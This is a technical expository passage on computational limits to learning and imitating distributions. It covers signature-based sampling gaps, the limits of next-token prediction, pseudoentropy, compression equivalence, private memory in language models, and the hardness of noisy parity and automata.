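Digital signatures show how such a gap arises. Suppose a source picks a random 256-bit message, signs it with its secret key, and outputs the message, the signature and the public key that anyone can use to check it. Suppose also that each message has exactly one valid signature. After reading the public key off the first sample, the learner can compute the exact probability of any string, which is 2⁻²⁵⁶ if the string contains that key and a valid signature, and zero otherwise.

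A sampler would have to forge signatures. As with pseudorandom functions, even a sampler at total variation distance 0.99 from the source would forge a valid signature on a new message about once in a hundred runs, and a secure scheme rules that out. The bank-card codes in the previous section were hard for evaluators too, because checking a code required the same secret key as making one.

The exact evaluator doesn't help to write a signature bit by bit either, because finding the probability that the next bit is 1 would require adding up the probabilities of every possible completion.

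*Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (2012) uses signatures to prove general results of this kind. The task, which Kalavasis and colleagues also study, is to produce more strings that satisfy an unknown rule. A learner may be unable to find the rule, or may find it and still be unable to produce strings that satisfy it. If secure signatures exist, the task is hard for any family of rules that can encode circuit satisfiability, provided that solutions can be translated in both directions between a circuit and the rule that encodes it. The paper also gives a family in which producing strings is easy once the rule is known, so the difficulty lies in finding the rule.

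### From sampling to labelling

Sampling is harder than evaluating for some families and easier for others, so no single family can show which is harder in general. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) avoids this problem by considering all small circuits at once. It compares learning to sample ("creating") with learning to label ("appreciating"). In Xiao's example, one program composes music like Beethoven's and another predicts which pieces Alice would like.

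The theorem states that if an efficient algorithm can learn to sample from every small circuit, then an efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit computes, as long as some fast program could have produced the inputs. The proof has three steps.

1. The sampling learner yields an inverter. By the 1994 argument, it would distinguish every candidate pseudorandom function from a random one. One-way functions then cannot exist, and some fast program can take a circuit and one of its outputs and return a random setting of the input bits that leads to that output.

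2. The labelled examples become samples. Each pair of an input and its label is a single string from an efficiently samplable source. The learner studies these strings and returns a circuit C that turns random bits into similar labelled examples.

3. The inverter labels new inputs. Given an input x, it finds random bits for which C produces an example with x as its input, and the label in that example is a prediction. Repeating this several times and taking the most common label makes the prediction reliable.

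The theorem holds even when the labels are noisy and follow no fixed rule. The learned rule then does nearly as well as the best small circuit. But the theorem requires an accurate sampler. Boosting, a standard technique, turns label predictions that are slightly better than chance into accurate ones, but Xiao knew of no equivalent for samplers.

The condition that a fast program can produce the inputs also matters. Xiao describes a setting where all programs can consult an artificial black box, and where learning to sample is easy but some function is hard to label on inputs that no fast program can produce. Xiao argues that the condition is mild in practice, because fast programs can presumably simulate any physical process.

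The theorem's first step can fail for a particular family of labelled examples, because a learner built for that family may handle it perfectly without being able to break pseudorandom functions. Such a learner has the circuit C but no inverter, so it can generate labelled examples but cannot make C produce the one for a given x.

Xiao gives an example based on squares modulo N. Each function takes two kinds of input. Given a position, it returns the bit of N at that position, and given a number, it returns whether that number is a square modulo N. If N has 2,048 bits, about 34,000 random examples are enough on average to reveal all of them. The learner can then make up examples of the second kind by choosing the answer first. For "yes" it outputs the square of a random number, and for "no" it outputs minus such a square. The primes in this family are chosen so that minus a square is always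 a non-square that passes the quick check. When N is 21, for example, 4 gets "yes" and 17, which is −4 modulo 21, gets "no". Numbers that fail the check also get "no". The made-up examples have exactly the right distribution, but deciding whether a number picked by someone else is a square is as hard as the quadratic residuosity problem.

Another example from Xiao uses several output bits of a pseudorandom permutation, which shuffles the set of strings of a given length. Predicting any of these bits from the input is hard. But a permutation maps a uniformly random input to a uniformly random output, so without the input, distinct output bits are independent fair coin tosses. To sample from this distribution, the learner only has to find which positions always agree and toss one coin for each group of matching positions.

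The one-way permutation example from the end of the previous section works like the one with squares. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* proves that no efficient learner can get the function's error below one quarter, because half of the inputs have easy labels and a learner can only guess on the other half. In the proof, both the learner and the program it outputs have black-box access to the permutation. The result is strong evidence against an earlier conjecture that if a class of functions is hard to learn, its input-label pairs are always hard to sample.

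Xiao's 2010 example is stronger in that it needs no black box and its functions have small circuits, which contain the secret primes. In the newer example, the learner fails because no fast program computes the hard labels. But the newer example is secure against quantum computers if its permutation is, while Xiao's is not, because Shor's quantum algorithm factors N and anyone who knows the primes can recognise squares.

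### What the imitator has to do

Judging a claim about imitation requires knowing whether the imitator only has to act or also has to compute how likely an act is. A program that answers email in someone's place only has to write replies. A program has to compute probabilities if it is used to flag messages that the person would almost never have written, or to stop an automated assistant from doing anything the person would do less than one time in a million.

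Whether a model can sample, compute probabilities, or do both depends partly on its type, and Tewari compares the main ones. Generative adversarial networks, which are trained to fool a classifier, produce samples but assign no probabilities. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in small steps, sample well, but recovering their probabilities is usually intractable. Variational autoencoders, which decode random numbers into outputs, provide only a lower bound on the probability. Next-token predictors can both sample and compute probabilities. So if someone uses a diffusion model to imitate a person's face or voice, even excellent samples don't show that the model can compute how likely a given clip is.

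The judge should also ask who chooses the situations in which the imitator acts. Suppose a person knows the prime factors of N and tells callers whether their numbers are squares modulo N. A learner that knows only N can write perfect transcripts of these calls, because it makes up both the question and the answer. If it had to answer real callers, it could only guess whenever a caller's number passed the quick check. A stand-in for a person gets its questions from other people, so the guarantee has to cover replies to messages the imitator didn't choose.

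## Checking the promised output: limits of predicting one token at a time

At each step, a next-token predictor must give the right probabilities for what comes next, based on earlier text that it can no longer change. For some sources that a fast program can sample from, no fast predictor can do this accurately.

The sources in this section have no good next-token predictor of polynomial size, even though they have no secret and anyone can read the programs that sample from them. More data, longer training or a better learning algorithm would not help. In the hardness-of-learning result, by contrast, a good predictor exists but is hard to find. The source D_k in the 1994 proof outputs a random string x followed by f_k(x), for a secret key k. Someone with the key can write a perfect next-token predictor, which gives each bit of x probability one half, then computes f_k(x) and gives each correct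 bit probability 1.

### Writing f(X) before X

Let f be a public one-way function from n bits to n bits. The source picks a random X and outputs f(X) followed by X. A program can easily sample from this source by choosing X and computing f(X) before it writes anything. A next-token predictor has to write f(X) first, and it keeps nothing between steps except the text. Once it has written the first n bits, y, it must invert f to continue with an input that f maps to y.

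*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a bound on the loss. Suppose a fast predictor has an excess loss of b bits on this source. To invert f at y, we give the predictor y as the text so far and let it write the other n bits. By the chain rule, its average excess loss on those bits is at most b. The true source always continues with an input that f maps to y, so the predictor must do the same with probability at least 2^(−b), as with the correct pairs of D_k.

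If an efficient predictor lost only b = log₂ n bits, it could be used to invert f with probability at least 1/n, which is too high for a one-way function. Every efficient predictor must therefore lose more than log₂ n bits. *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Agrawal, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives a stronger bound, in which the loss grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n. If no feasible program inverts f more than once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, every feasible predictor loses at least about 100 bits. The proof assumes that f resists even attackers with a polynomial amount of data built in, because the weights of a trained model could contain such data.

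The predictor also fails when measured by total variation distance. If its distance from the source is v, the same procedure inverts f with probability at least (1 − v)². For each y, the overlap between the two distributions is at most the probability that the source outputs y, and also at most the probability that the predictor writes y and then completes it correctly. The overlap is therefore at most the square root of the product of these two probabilities, and summing over all y with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound. Even a predictor at distance 0.99 would invert f with probability at least 1 in 10,000.

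Arnon and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Wu with a version in which the source writes a number followed by its prime factors. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce such sentences by first picking two random primes and multiplying them. A predictor has to write the product first and then factor it. Factoring is easy for 8,633 (89 × 97), but not when the primes have hundreds of digits.

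Cao and Vempala state that for long enough strings, every efficient predictor is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from this source. Their assumption, that no efficient program can factor more than 1% of such products, guarantees a distance of only 0.9 by the bound above. The usual, stronger assumption that the success rate is negligible does give 0.99.

The order of writing can determine whether a fast predictor exists, even for records with exactly the same information. If the source writes the primes first and the product after them, a predictor only has to multiply.

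An efficient test can expose the predictor's failure by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result with the number before them. The predictor therefore doesn't meet even the weaker standard of imitation, under which only efficient tests count.

### What minimizing the loss does guarantee

Language models nevertheless write long coherent texts, and Cao and Vempala's main theorem offers a partial explanation. It concerns tests that a small recurrent neural network can run on the text so far and the next k tokens. (A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory.) If a developer minimizes next-token loss over networks of a suitable size, with probability at least 0.9 no such test can tell the model's next k tokens from the true ones with an average advantage above ε. The model's size is polynomial in k, 1/ε and the size of the tests, and doesn't depend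 on the document's length.

The proof uses any successful test to build a better model. Suppose a test rejects the model's continuations more often than the true ones, with advantage α. We can multiply the probability of each block of k tokens that the test rejects by e^(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the average loss per token by at least α²/(4k) nats. If no slightly larger network can reduce a model's loss by that much, the model must already pass every such test, including tests the developer doesn't know about.

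To rescale the probabilities one token at a time, the improved model has to add up the probabilities of all possible blocks of k tokens, so its running time grows exponentially in k, by a factor of (k·2^k) raised to a power proportional to k/ε². If the unspecified constant in that power is 1, blocks of 10 tokens and an ε of 0.1 give a factor of about 10⁴⁰¹⁰. The guarantee is compatible with the factoring example, because a model that ran long enough to pass the multiplication test for large numbers could also factor them by trial and error. The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the minimum of the loss.

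### Easy scores and hard next symbols

An earlier paper, *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), found a related limit without cryptography. For some sources, a fast program can compute a score proportional to the probability of any finished string, but computing the probability of the next symbol, even approximately, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

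For example, a string might consist of a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make the formula true. Checking a finished string takes one pass through the formula. But to predict the first value after the formula, a program must determine whether any solution starts with that value. A program that could do this at each step could find a solution one value at a time.

The limit holds for any amount of data and training, as long as the number of parameters grows only polynomially with the length of the strings. Lin and colleagues show that the model fails on long enough strings even if an all-knowing oracle supplies its parameters, assuming that polynomial-size circuits can't solve every problem in NP. An exponentially large model would avoid the limit because it could store all the answers in advance.

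This result is less relevant to imitating a person than the one about f(X) and X. It concerns sources that are easy to score but not necessarily easy to sample from, whereas people usually assume that some fast program could produce a person's behaviour. It also shows hardness only in the worst case, so a predictor might still do well on typical strings. The source that outputs f(X) and X is easy to sample from, and predictors fail on its typical strings.

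A next-token predictor does more than an evaluator, which only gives the probability of a finished string. Predicting the next token requires the total probability of all strings that begin with a given prefix. These totals can be computed from cumulative probabilities, where a string's cumulative probability is the total probability of that string and all strings before it in dictionary order. Suppose a source outputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The cumulative probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Strings that start with 1 are adjacent in dictionary order, so their total probability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The probability of 10 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so after a 1, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.3/0.7, or about 43%.

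*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves that for any predictor with a polynomial-size vocabulary, the next-token probabilities are efficiently computable if and only if the cumulative probabilities are. Arnon and colleagues cite a similar 2026 result by Fortnow, that a program can sample from a source by computing next-token probabilities efficiently if and only if the cumulative probabilities are efficiently computable. An exact evaluator is not enough to compute either kind of probability efficiently, as the digital signatures in the previous section showed.

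### Apparent entropy and the best possible predictor

The pseudoentropy of a source determines the lowest loss an efficient predictor can achieve on it. A source has pseudoentropy of at least h bits if some other source has at least h bits of entropy and no efficient test can tell the two apart. The output of a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 has at most 128 bits of entropy but 256 bits of pseudoentropy.

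A predictor reads from left to right, so the relevant measure for it is next-bit pseudoentropy. This is the sum, over all positions, of the most entropy that the next bit can appear to have to an efficient observer who has read the true text up to that point. It can be much larger than pseudoentropy. *Characterizing Pseudoentropy and Simplifying Pseudorandom Generator Constructions* (Vadhan and Zheng, 2011) gives an example in which the source writes the generator's 256-bit output followed by the 128-bit seed. An observer who has the whole string can run the generator on the seed and check the result, so the string can't pass for one with noticeably more than 128 bits of entropy. An observer who reads from left to right sees 256 bits that look random before the seed arrives, so the next-bit pseudoentropy is at least 256.

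Vadhan and Zheng proved that the gap between a token's apparent and true entropy, given the text before it, equals the loss of the best efficient predictor. The loss here is the KL divergence between the token's true distribution and the predictor's. The equality holds up to arbitrarily small errors and polynomial changes in running time, and summing over positions extends it to whole texts.

The harder half of the proof assumes that the token does not appear to have δ extra bits of entropy. This means that for every rule that draws the token with δ extra bits of entropy, some efficient test can distinguish the rule's tokens from the true ones.

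1. The min-max theorem of game theory turns these many tests into one test that works against all such rules at once. For each text and each possible next token, this test gives a score, which is higher on average for true tokens.

2. A sampler draws each token with probability proportional to 2^(c × score). The constant c is the largest one for which the sampler still has δ bits of extra entropy.

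3. The sampler's KL divergence from the source then equals δ minus c times the test's advantage against the sampler, so it is below δ.

The second step goes through every possible token, so the theorem covers only vocabularies of polynomial size. It is false for long blocks. Suppose f is a one-way permutation and a program must output all of X at once after reading f(X). This task is very hard, yet X appears to have no extra entropy, because anyone can check a candidate by applying f to it and comparing the result with f(X).

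The theorem also applies to this source when a program predicts one bit at a time. Every efficient program loses at least log₂ n bits in total on X, so one that predicts bit by bit loses an average of at least (log₂ n)/n bits per bit of X. Otherwise, running it n times in a row would produce all of X with a smaller total loss. Vadhan and Zheng conclude that f(X) followed by X has next-bit pseudoentropy of at least n + log₂ n, while its true entropy is n. For n = 1,000, the gap is at least about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per bit of X.

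The theorem covers every efficient predictor, including those that no learning algorithm would ever find. Arnon and colleagues point out that the limitation therefore "persists even when training and model selection are unrestricted". The smallest cross-entropy that an efficient predictor can reach is the next-bit pseudoentropy of the source. If the training loss stops falling however large the model becomes, its final value is at best an estimate of this pseudoentropy, and the true entropy may be much lower.

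### Prediction as order-preserving compression

Mazor and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of file compression. A compression scheme replaces each string with a codeword. A scheme is monotone if the codewords have the same dictionary order as the strings they replace. They prove that efficient next-token predictors and efficient monotone compression schemes are equivalent to within 2 bits.

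Arithmetic coding turns a predictor into a compression scheme. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per string, in dictionary order, each as wide as the predictor's probability for that string. In the example with four strings, 00 gets the interval from 0 to 0.1, 01 gets 0.1 to 0.3, 10 gets 0.3 to 0.6, and 11 gets 0.6 to 1. A string's codeword is the first few binary digits of its interval's midpoint, with just enough digits to identify the interval. The codewords here are 00001, 0011, 011 and 110, in the same order. A string with probability q gets a codeword of at most log₂(1/q) + 2 bits, so the average length exceeds the entropy by at most the predictor's excess loss plus 2.

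In the other direction, an order-preserving compression scheme can be turned into a next-token predictor with no added loss. Suppose we toss a fair coin until the results form a codeword, then output the string it encodes. A string with a codeword of length L comes out with probability at least 2^(−L), so its loss is at most L. To find the next-token probabilities, a program needs the share of coin sequences that produce strings with a given beginning. Because the scheme preserves order, these sequences form a single interval, and a binary search quickly finds its two ends.

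Without the order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. Suppose g is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed, and the source outputs g(x) followed by x for a random n-bit x. An efficient scheme can compress each string to its last n bits, since g(x) is easy to recompute from x. No scheme can do better, because the source has n bits of entropy. Yet for any constant ε above zero and all large enough n, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits. Each string has 3n bits, so the excess loss is at least (1 − ε)/3 bits per bit of text.

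The proof takes the threshold test used to show that evaluators are hard to learn and applies it to the first 2n bits of the string. Any predictor needs at least 2n bits on average for truly random strings of that length. A predictor that lost less than (1 − ε)n bits would need at most (2 − ε)n bits on average for the generator's output, so the test would distinguish that output from truly random strings.

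Predictors built from ordinary compression programs do much worse than language models, while compression programs built from language models do well. Mazor and colleagues suggest this may be because a compressor, unlike a predictor, can start with the end of the string.

They also prove a converse. If no one-way functions exist, not even ones that are hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, then any efficient compression scheme for binary strings yields an efficient predictor that is almost as good, apart from a small error in total variation distance.

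### Private memory and hidden reasoning

All these limits assume that a predictor keeps nothing between steps except the text. A language model's cache of intermediate results is consistent with this assumption, because the text determines what is in the cache. But a program with n private bits of memory can easily write f(X) followed by X. It picks X in the first step, stores it, writes f(X), and then copies X from memory.

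Arnon and colleagues worked out how much private memory is needed. They proved that a sampler without private memory can approximate any sampler with k private bits, using more computation by a factor of about 2^k times a polynomial in the other quantities. The sampler without private memory reconstructs the missing memory from the visible text. It runs the original sampler's first step many times and keeps the private states from the runs that produced the actual first token. It then runs the second step many times from those states, again keeps the states from runs that match the text, and continues this way up to the current position. It adds one to the count of every possible state so that none gets probability zero.

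The procedure takes polynomial time when k, the number of private bits, is at most a constant multiple of log n, so a memory of that size can't remove the obstacle. Even so, for a text of 1,000 bits, 10 private bits and a total loss of 0.1 bits, it uses about 82 billion runs for each earlier position, and each further private bit doubles that number. At 128 private bits, the factor 2^k puts the procedure out of reach of any computer.

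Whether a much more efficient replacement exists is less certain. Arnon and colleagues prove that any method that estimates the distribution of the private state from independent samples needs at least 3·2^(k−3) samples in the worst case to come within a quarter of a bit. Other kinds of methods might be more efficient.

A sampler that stores a pseudorandom generator's seed can write the generator's output exactly, but no efficient sampler with only about log n private bits can do so with negligible loss, whatever fixed order it writes the bits in. Yet efficient observers can't detect the failure of a predictor that writes random bits. It passes every efficient test, even though its KL divergence from the source is at least the output length minus the seed length. When the source is f(X) followed by X, an observer can detect the failure by applying f. Whether the obstacle matters for a claim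 about imitation therefore depends on the measure of closeness as well as the source.

Another way to avoid this limit is to use an insertion model, which can place each new token anywhere in the text. It can write X first and then insert the bits of f(X) in front of it, which lets it sample from the source exactly without private memory. Assuming one-way functions exist, Arnon and colleagues construct a pseudorandom generator whose output an insertion model can write.

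Insertion can also fail. In the paper's counterexample, the source encodes X and f(X) in 2t tokens so that any t of them determine f(X) but reveal nothing else about X, while all 2t determine both. Whatever order the model chooses, its first t tokens determine f(X) but not X, so it has to invert f to finish the text. The proof assumes very strong one-way functions and a vocabulary that grows exponentially with the length of the text.

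Many current language models write hidden reasoning before their visible reply, which gives them thousands of bits of private memory. Such a model can write two primes in its hidden reasoning, multiply them, and then output the product followed by the factors. The theorems about predicting one token at a time don't rule out that this kind of model can sample accurately from such a source.

Hidden reasoning means that the model's probabilities for the visible text are no longer easy to compute, because the probability of a reply is now a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it. This makes it harder to support any claim that needs those probabilities. Lin and colleagues accordingly classify models with hidden variables as able to sample quickly but unable to score a given string quickly. They also describe energy-based models, which score whole strings but give up fast sampling,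 and lookup models, which store answers in advance but give up a compact size.

Hidden reasoning also doesn't help a model recover secrets behind a value that someone else supplied. For example, a model that runs in polynomial time can't factor another person's product of two large primes, even if it reasons privately. This matters when an imitator takes over partway through a record. Suppose a person picks two large primes on Monday, publishes their product, and reveals the primes on Friday. An imitator that started on Monday with private memory could do the same with its own primes. An imitator that took over on Wednesday with only the public record couldn't reveal the person's primes, although the person could do so easily. A guarantee therefore has to specify whether the imitator starts fresh or continues the person's history, and whether it receives any private notes.

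Finally, private memory doesn't make D_k any easier to learn, because the 1994 theorem covers every efficient sampler, whatever it stores between steps.

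## Simple sources that are already hard to learn

The hard sources in the 1994 proof contain a pseudorandom function, which is about as complicated as a modern cipher. Much simpler sources are also hard to learn. One of them outputs random bits, tracks a single yes-or-no fact about them, and gives that fact, with occasional errors, as its last bit. Failing to learn this source also leads to a much smaller loss, about half a bit per string instead of nearly n bits.

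### Noisy parity

Suppose a source has a secret set S of positions among n bits. For each example, it draws a string x of n random bits and labels it 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the positions in S, and 0 otherwise. It then flips the label with probability η. Learning to predict the labels of new inputs from such examples is called the noisy parity problem, or learning parity with noise (LPN). Cryptographers have used its difficulty to build encryption schemes and a login protocol that a person could carry out by hand.

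Without noise the problem is easy. Suppose n is 4 and S contains positions 1 and 3. The input 1011 has label 0, and 0011 has label 1. Adding the two inputs bit by bit, where 1 + 1 counts as 0, gives 1000, and adding the labels gives 1. So 1000 has label 1, and since its only 1 is at position 1, S must contain position 1. Gaussian elimination combines examples in this way to find S from slightly more than n of them.

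Noise spoils Gaussian elimination because every addition makes an error more likely. If the noise rate η is 10%, the sum of two labels is right when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2018; first published in a journal in 2003) proves that a sum of s labels is right with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s/2. With 1,000 bits, Gaussian elimination typically adds up about 500 examples, so at this noise rate the probability that the result is right exceeds 1/2 by less than 10⁻⁴⁸.

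The obstacle is computation rather than data. With 10% noise, each label carries up to 0.53 bits about S, so about 2,500 examples are enough to determine which of 1,000 positions are in S. But a program that checked every possible set would have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

Blum and colleagues found a faster method that uses far more examples, so that it needs to add up only a few at a time.

1. Split the bits into four blocks of 25 and collect 4 × 2²⁵ examples, or about 134 million.

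2. Group the examples that have the same last block. In each group, pick one example, add it to all the others, and discard it. Every remaining example now has zeros in its last block.

3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. At least 2²⁵ examples remain. Each is a sum of eight original examples and has zeros everywhere except in its first block.

4. Look for the input 1000…0, which is among them with probability of about 63%. Its label shows whether S contains position 1, and it is right about 58% of the time.

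Repeating this with fresh examples to get 1,000 such labels, then taking a majority vote, gives the wrong answer less than one time in a million. The whole procedure uses about 200 billion examples, while brute force would have to try about 10³⁰ sets. So a noisy parity over 100 bits is feasible to learn. With 1,000 bits, no even split into blocks brings the total number of examples below 10⁵⁰.

Both the running time and the number of examples grow as 2^(O(n/log n)), where O(·) hides a constant factor. Vadim Lyubashevsky later cut the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ above zero, by making new examples from random sums of the available ones. This raises the running time to 2^(O(n/log log n)). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes these two algorithms as still the best known after more than 20 years.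 Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm or proved that none exists.

Algorithms that use their data only through statistical queries provably cannot learn parities efficiently. A statistical query returns the average of some property over single examples, such as how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1, to within a stated tolerance. Blum and colleagues note that many learning algorithms use their data only in this way. To learn parities over n bits, such an algorithm needs at least 2^(n/3)/2 queries or a tolerance finer than about 2^(-n/3), even without noise. This bound doesn't depend on any cryptographic assumption. It doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination, which combines whole examples instead of averaging over them.

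The difficulty also extends beyond a few contrived sets. A program can choose a random set R and add the parity of x on R to every label. The labels then follow the parity of x on a new, completely random set, made up of the positions in exactly one of S and R. If a learner succeeded on only one set in a thousand, the program could keep drawing new sets R, check each answer on fresh examples, and find S after about a thousand tries. *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for a fixed number of examples. An algorithm that solves a small share ε of instances can be turned into one that solves a share 1 − δ of instances with n/k bits and noise η/k, where k is proportional to (1/δ)·log(1/ε).

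### An automaton with two tracks

Kearns and colleagues turned noisy parity into a source with very little memory. Their automaton writes the bits of x one at a time while storing its position and whether the number of 1s so far at positions in S is even or odd. Its states form two parallel tracks, one for even and one for odd. Here is the whole automaton for three bits and a label, where S contains positions 1 and 3 and the noise rate is 10%.

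| State | Writes 0 and moves to | Writes 1 and moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Even 1 (probability 0.5) | Odd 1 (0.5) |
| Even 1 | Even 2 (0.5) | Even 2 (0.5) |
| Odd 1 | Odd 2 (0.5) | Odd 2 (0.5) |
| Even 2 | Even 3 (0.5) | Odd 3 (0.5) |
| Odd 2 | Odd 3 (0.5) | Even 3 (0.5) |
| Even 3 | End (0.9) | End (0.1) |
| Odd 3 | End (0.1) | End (0.9) |

The machine switches tracks when it writes a 1 at position 1 or 3. Position 2 isn't in S, so the machine stays on the same track there whichever bit it writes. If it writes 101, it goes through Odd 1 and Odd 2 to Even 3, then adds a 0 with probability 0.9. The string 1010 therefore has probability 0.1125, and 1011 has probability 0.0125. To write 1,000 bits and a label, the machine needs 2,001 states plus an end state.

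Theorem 16 of the 1994 paper shows that no efficient learner can output an accurate evaluator for every probabilistic automaton with polynomially many states, even if the automata write only 0s and 1s. The proof assumes that, for some constant noise rate below one half, no efficient algorithm can learn parities from random noisy examples.

The proof uses an evaluator to compute the parity, again by choosing whichever label for a given input x the evaluator makes more probable. If this label is wrong for some x, the evaluator gives the right one a probability of at most one half, so its average excess loss for that x is at least 1 − H(η) bits, where H(η) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. With 10% noise this is 0.531 bits, the same as the excess loss from treating a 90% coin as fair. By the chain rule, an evaluator whose total excess loss is at most ε × 0.531 bits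 therefore gives the wrong label for at most a fraction ε of inputs.

A model with an excess loss of 0.0053 bits therefore gives the right label for 99% of inputs. To find out whether S contains position 5, we can take a random x, flip its fifth bit, and check whether the model's label changes. This test is right at least 98% of the time, and a majority vote over many inputs gives the answer. We can find S by repeating this for every position.

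A learner that ignores S and treats every bit as a fair coin is correct for all of x and wrong only for the label. Its loss is 0.531 bits per string higher than a perfect model's. For a string of 1,001 bits, its loss is 1 bit per bit of text, compared with about 0.9995 for a perfect model, a difference an engineer would probably not notice in a training log. But someone who knows S would see the label match the parity 90% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the model, so the total variation distance is 0.4.

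An efficient learner probably can't save even a small part of the 0.531 bits. Cryptographers usually assume that no efficient program can tell noisy parity examples from examples whose labels are coin tosses. A learned evaluator that averaged noticeably less than n + 1 bits per string on fresh parity examples would tell the two apart, by the same kind of code-length test as for pseudorandom functions. (To keep rare, extremely long codes from distorting the average, the program can mix the evaluator with a little of the uniform distribution.)

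The loss is small because each string contains only one noisy label. If a source writes 100 such blocks, an efficient learner loses about 53 bits, although the loss per bit of text is the same. Knowing the hidden structure reduces the loss by 0.92 bits per label at 1% noise, 0.19 bits at 25% and 0.03 bits at 40%.

Theorem 16 doesn't rule out learning to sample from these automata. But the same argument applies to any program that draws a label for a given x, since we can run the program many times on the same x and take the most common label. It therefore applies to a program that only has to answer the messages it is given, whether or not the program can compute probabilities.

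### Hidden Markov models and linear recurrent networks

A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and outputs a symbol that depends only on its current state. Engineers have long used these models for speech and text. The two-track automaton becomes a hidden Markov model if each hidden state records the position, the track and the bit just output, and this needs at most four states per position. In 2005 Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch proved that learning hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as learning noisy parity.

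Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found the same difficulty in a simple kind of language model, in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. The model keeps a short list of numbers as its state, multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next token's probabilities from the result. They prove that such a model can generate any noisy parity exactly with a state of two numbers.

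One number is enough. It starts at 1 and changes sign whenever the model writes a 1 at a position in S. The model gives 0 and 1 equal probability until the last step, where the label is 0 with probability 0.9 if the number is 1 and 0.1 if it is −1.

If no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a rough approximation to S from noisy parity examples, then no polynomial-time algorithm can use samples to learn every model of this kind to within a small total variation distance. But a learner that can ask for the model's next-token probabilities after any text it chooses can learn these models efficiently.

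The same paper reports measurements on real language models, including versions of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba. The researchers built large tables of the models' (suitably centred) log-probabilities, with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each possible continuation. The tables had approximately low rank, meaning a few underlying patterns account for most of their content. Such a simple structure does not guarantee that a source is easy to learn from samples. The table for a noisy parity has a rank of at most two, because the only thing that matters about the beginning of a string is whether its count so far is even or odd.

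### Being told which symbols can come next

A learner might do better if its data also showed what the source could have written. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, studied this question for deterministic finite automata, which are machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a fixed set of states, and accept or reject the string at the end. The sets of strings they accept are called regular languages. The learner sees accepted strings and is told, at every position, whether the string so far would be accepted and which next symbols could still lead to an accepted string. Someone can collect similar information by querying a language model that excludes unlikely tokens.

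These labels can help a great deal. Suppose a string is accepted only if certain positions contain certain bits. At a position that must contain 1, the label for the symbol 0 shows that no accepted string continues that way, so the labels on a single example reveal the whole rule.

For automata in general, however, the labels don't remove the difficulty. Suppose an automaton A accepts some strings of length N. With at most N + 1 additional states, we can build an automaton for strings of length N + 1 that accepts u followed by 1 for every string u of length N, and u followed by 0 exactly when A accepts u. Before position N, both next symbols are always possible and no string is complete, so the labels are the same for every A. After position N, the label for the symbol 0 shows whether A accepts u, which is the same information an ordinary labelled example gives.

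An efficient learner for the enriched data would therefore also learn from ordinary accept-or-reject labels. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result also covers these automata, so efficiently learning them from ordinary labels, even slightly better than chance, would make it possible to invert RSA encryption or factor certain large numbers. The result holds whatever kind of program the learner outputs, including a neural network. Bhattamishra and colleagues argued in a 2023 workshop paper that efficient learning was possible with the enriched data, but later found their argument to be incorrect.

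This result needs no noise, but it needs inputs from a distribution that makes the problem hard, such as encrypted messages. In Theorem 16, the inputs are uniformly random and the noise makes the problem hard.

### When the model class misses the source

Many sources in this section would be easy to learn if the learner knew the right features in advance. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied models that compute next-token probabilities from a known list of d features of the text, with unknown weights. If the source is exactly such a model, ordinary training on next-token loss finds a good approximation in polynomial time. The approximation's error is roughly proportional to d divided by the number of texts, regardless of their length.

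They measured the error by squared Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two distributions' probabilities. Total variation distance is at most the Hellinger distance, so imitation is nearly exact when the Hellinger distance is small.

No model class is likely to contain an exact model of a real person. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared distance of ε² from the source, and each text has H tokens. Training on next-token loss can then end with a squared distance of about ε²H, even with unlimited data. If ε² is one in a million and H is 10,000, this is about 0.01, ignoring constant factors, so the total variation distance could be around 0.1 even though the class contains a model within 0.001.

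Unlimited computing power would solve this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error of a statistical method, the ρ-estimator, is within a constant factor of the error of the best model in the class, however long the texts are. But the method has to compare every pair of models on whole texts, which is impractical for large classes.

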